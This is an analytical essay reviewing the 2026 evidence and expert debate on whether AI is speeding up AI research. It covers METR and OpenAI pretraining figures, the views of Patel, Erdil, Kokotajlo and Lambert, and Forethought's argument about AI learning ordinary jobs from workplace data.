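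Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share of the acceleration for a different reason. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but that doesn't cover the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that the extra experiments reduce AI's share to less than half. That would make the result less relevant to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips hardly grows.

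OpenAI has since published evidence on pretraining, the stage that depends most on text. It measured how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of its own code that none of them had been trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

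Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory. The figures don't show what caused the improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power. This explanation doesn't require AI to have accelerated progress, but it does imply that OpenAI had enough data to benefit from much larger training runs, at least for code, which models can also write and test themselves. The sample contains no evidence about medicine or law.

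Developers can also improve a model by means other than pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel stressed that models need far more data than people do. He would then have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026).

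The reasons included METR's report and the growing use of AI inside the leading companies. Anthropic said that by August, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But the argument rests mainly on AI's progress in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

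Patel concedes that AI is much better at proving theorems than at asking new questions or founding new fields. He argues that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains better models. He thinks most progress there comes from combining existing ideas and testing them persistently. As an example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

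Patel still thinks models learn inefficiently, but he now claims that AI researchers could fix this without first collecting vast amounts of data, because they can measure whether a new method works. One measure is prediction error on unseen text. Another is how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which tests sample efficiency fairly directly.

He also suggests testing whether an AI that has read only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. This is a poor test because those texts lack the later physics and measurements Einstein relied on. An AI might propose the theory but would have no evidence for preferring it.

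### The case against a software-only explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion on 27 November between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027. Erdil describes the explosion as a loop in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed amount of computing power and, apart from synthetic data, a roughly fixed amount of data. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is 2040.

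Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. His view is close to Forethought's, but it assumes that AI starts to speed up AI research before those weaknesses become a serious obstacle.

The 2026 measurements don't show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right. Anthropic and OpenAI sped up while their computing power was growing and while they could still buy data from human experts, so neither company has tested the loop that Erdil doubts. But their results make the first part of Kokotajlo's forecast, the automation of AI research, more plausible than it was a year earlier.

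Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about language models, accepts the acceleration but expects less from it. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier to run, but doesn't think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". OpenAI's uneven results fit his view that AI will take over some parts of research long before others. However, one of the agents' weakest areas is inference code, which is engineering, where he expects models to be strong.

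### From the data centre to other jobs

An AI that had become superhuman at AI research would still know little about most workplaces. Forethought expects it to learn about them quickly, because learning methods transfer to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images and sound. People do string theory with the same kind of brain that their ancestors used for hunting. An AI company could also test each new method on unfamiliar tasks and keep the methods that transfer, which evolution never did.

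These examples show that a learning method can be general, but each new field still required its own data. The examples also include only successes. AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator of the game, so it can't run a factory without changes. The most convincing evidence of transfer from games and code to physical work would be a method developed only on digital tasks that learned a real job from about as much experience as a person needs. This result would follow from Forethought's argument, but the essay reports no such test.

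AI might change the world without learning every job. In Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. If so, poor data on factories or hospitals would delay automating those workplaces but wouldn't make the system harmless.

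Forethought calculates that data on ordinary jobs could accumulate quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have more than 300 years of experience after four months. But because the recordings would all cover the same four months, they might miss the annual accounts, the winter peak in a hospital or a fault that stops a machine once every five years. And if only one person does a particular job, the AI would have to learn by following that person, as an apprentice does.

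Employers may also refuse to share the data. Many companies rely on private knowledge to keep competitors out, and AI firms currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects money to overcome much of this resistance, because an AI trained on a company's records could be worth more to the whole economy than to that company. A company could also commission a model that learns from its data and works only for it. This would keep the knowledge private, but AI would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their records.

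Forethought acknowledges that managers might hold out for a higher price or distrust the AI company, and that employees might resist being replaced. It still guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion, because firms that refused would lose to their competitors. This reasoning is weaker for public hospitals, courts and schools, which competitors can't easily drive out of business.

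Slow adoption is a separate limit, since a hospital might take years to start using an AI that already had all the data it needed. Slow adoption would also make data scarcer, because organisations that don't use AI produce no record of where it fails in their work.
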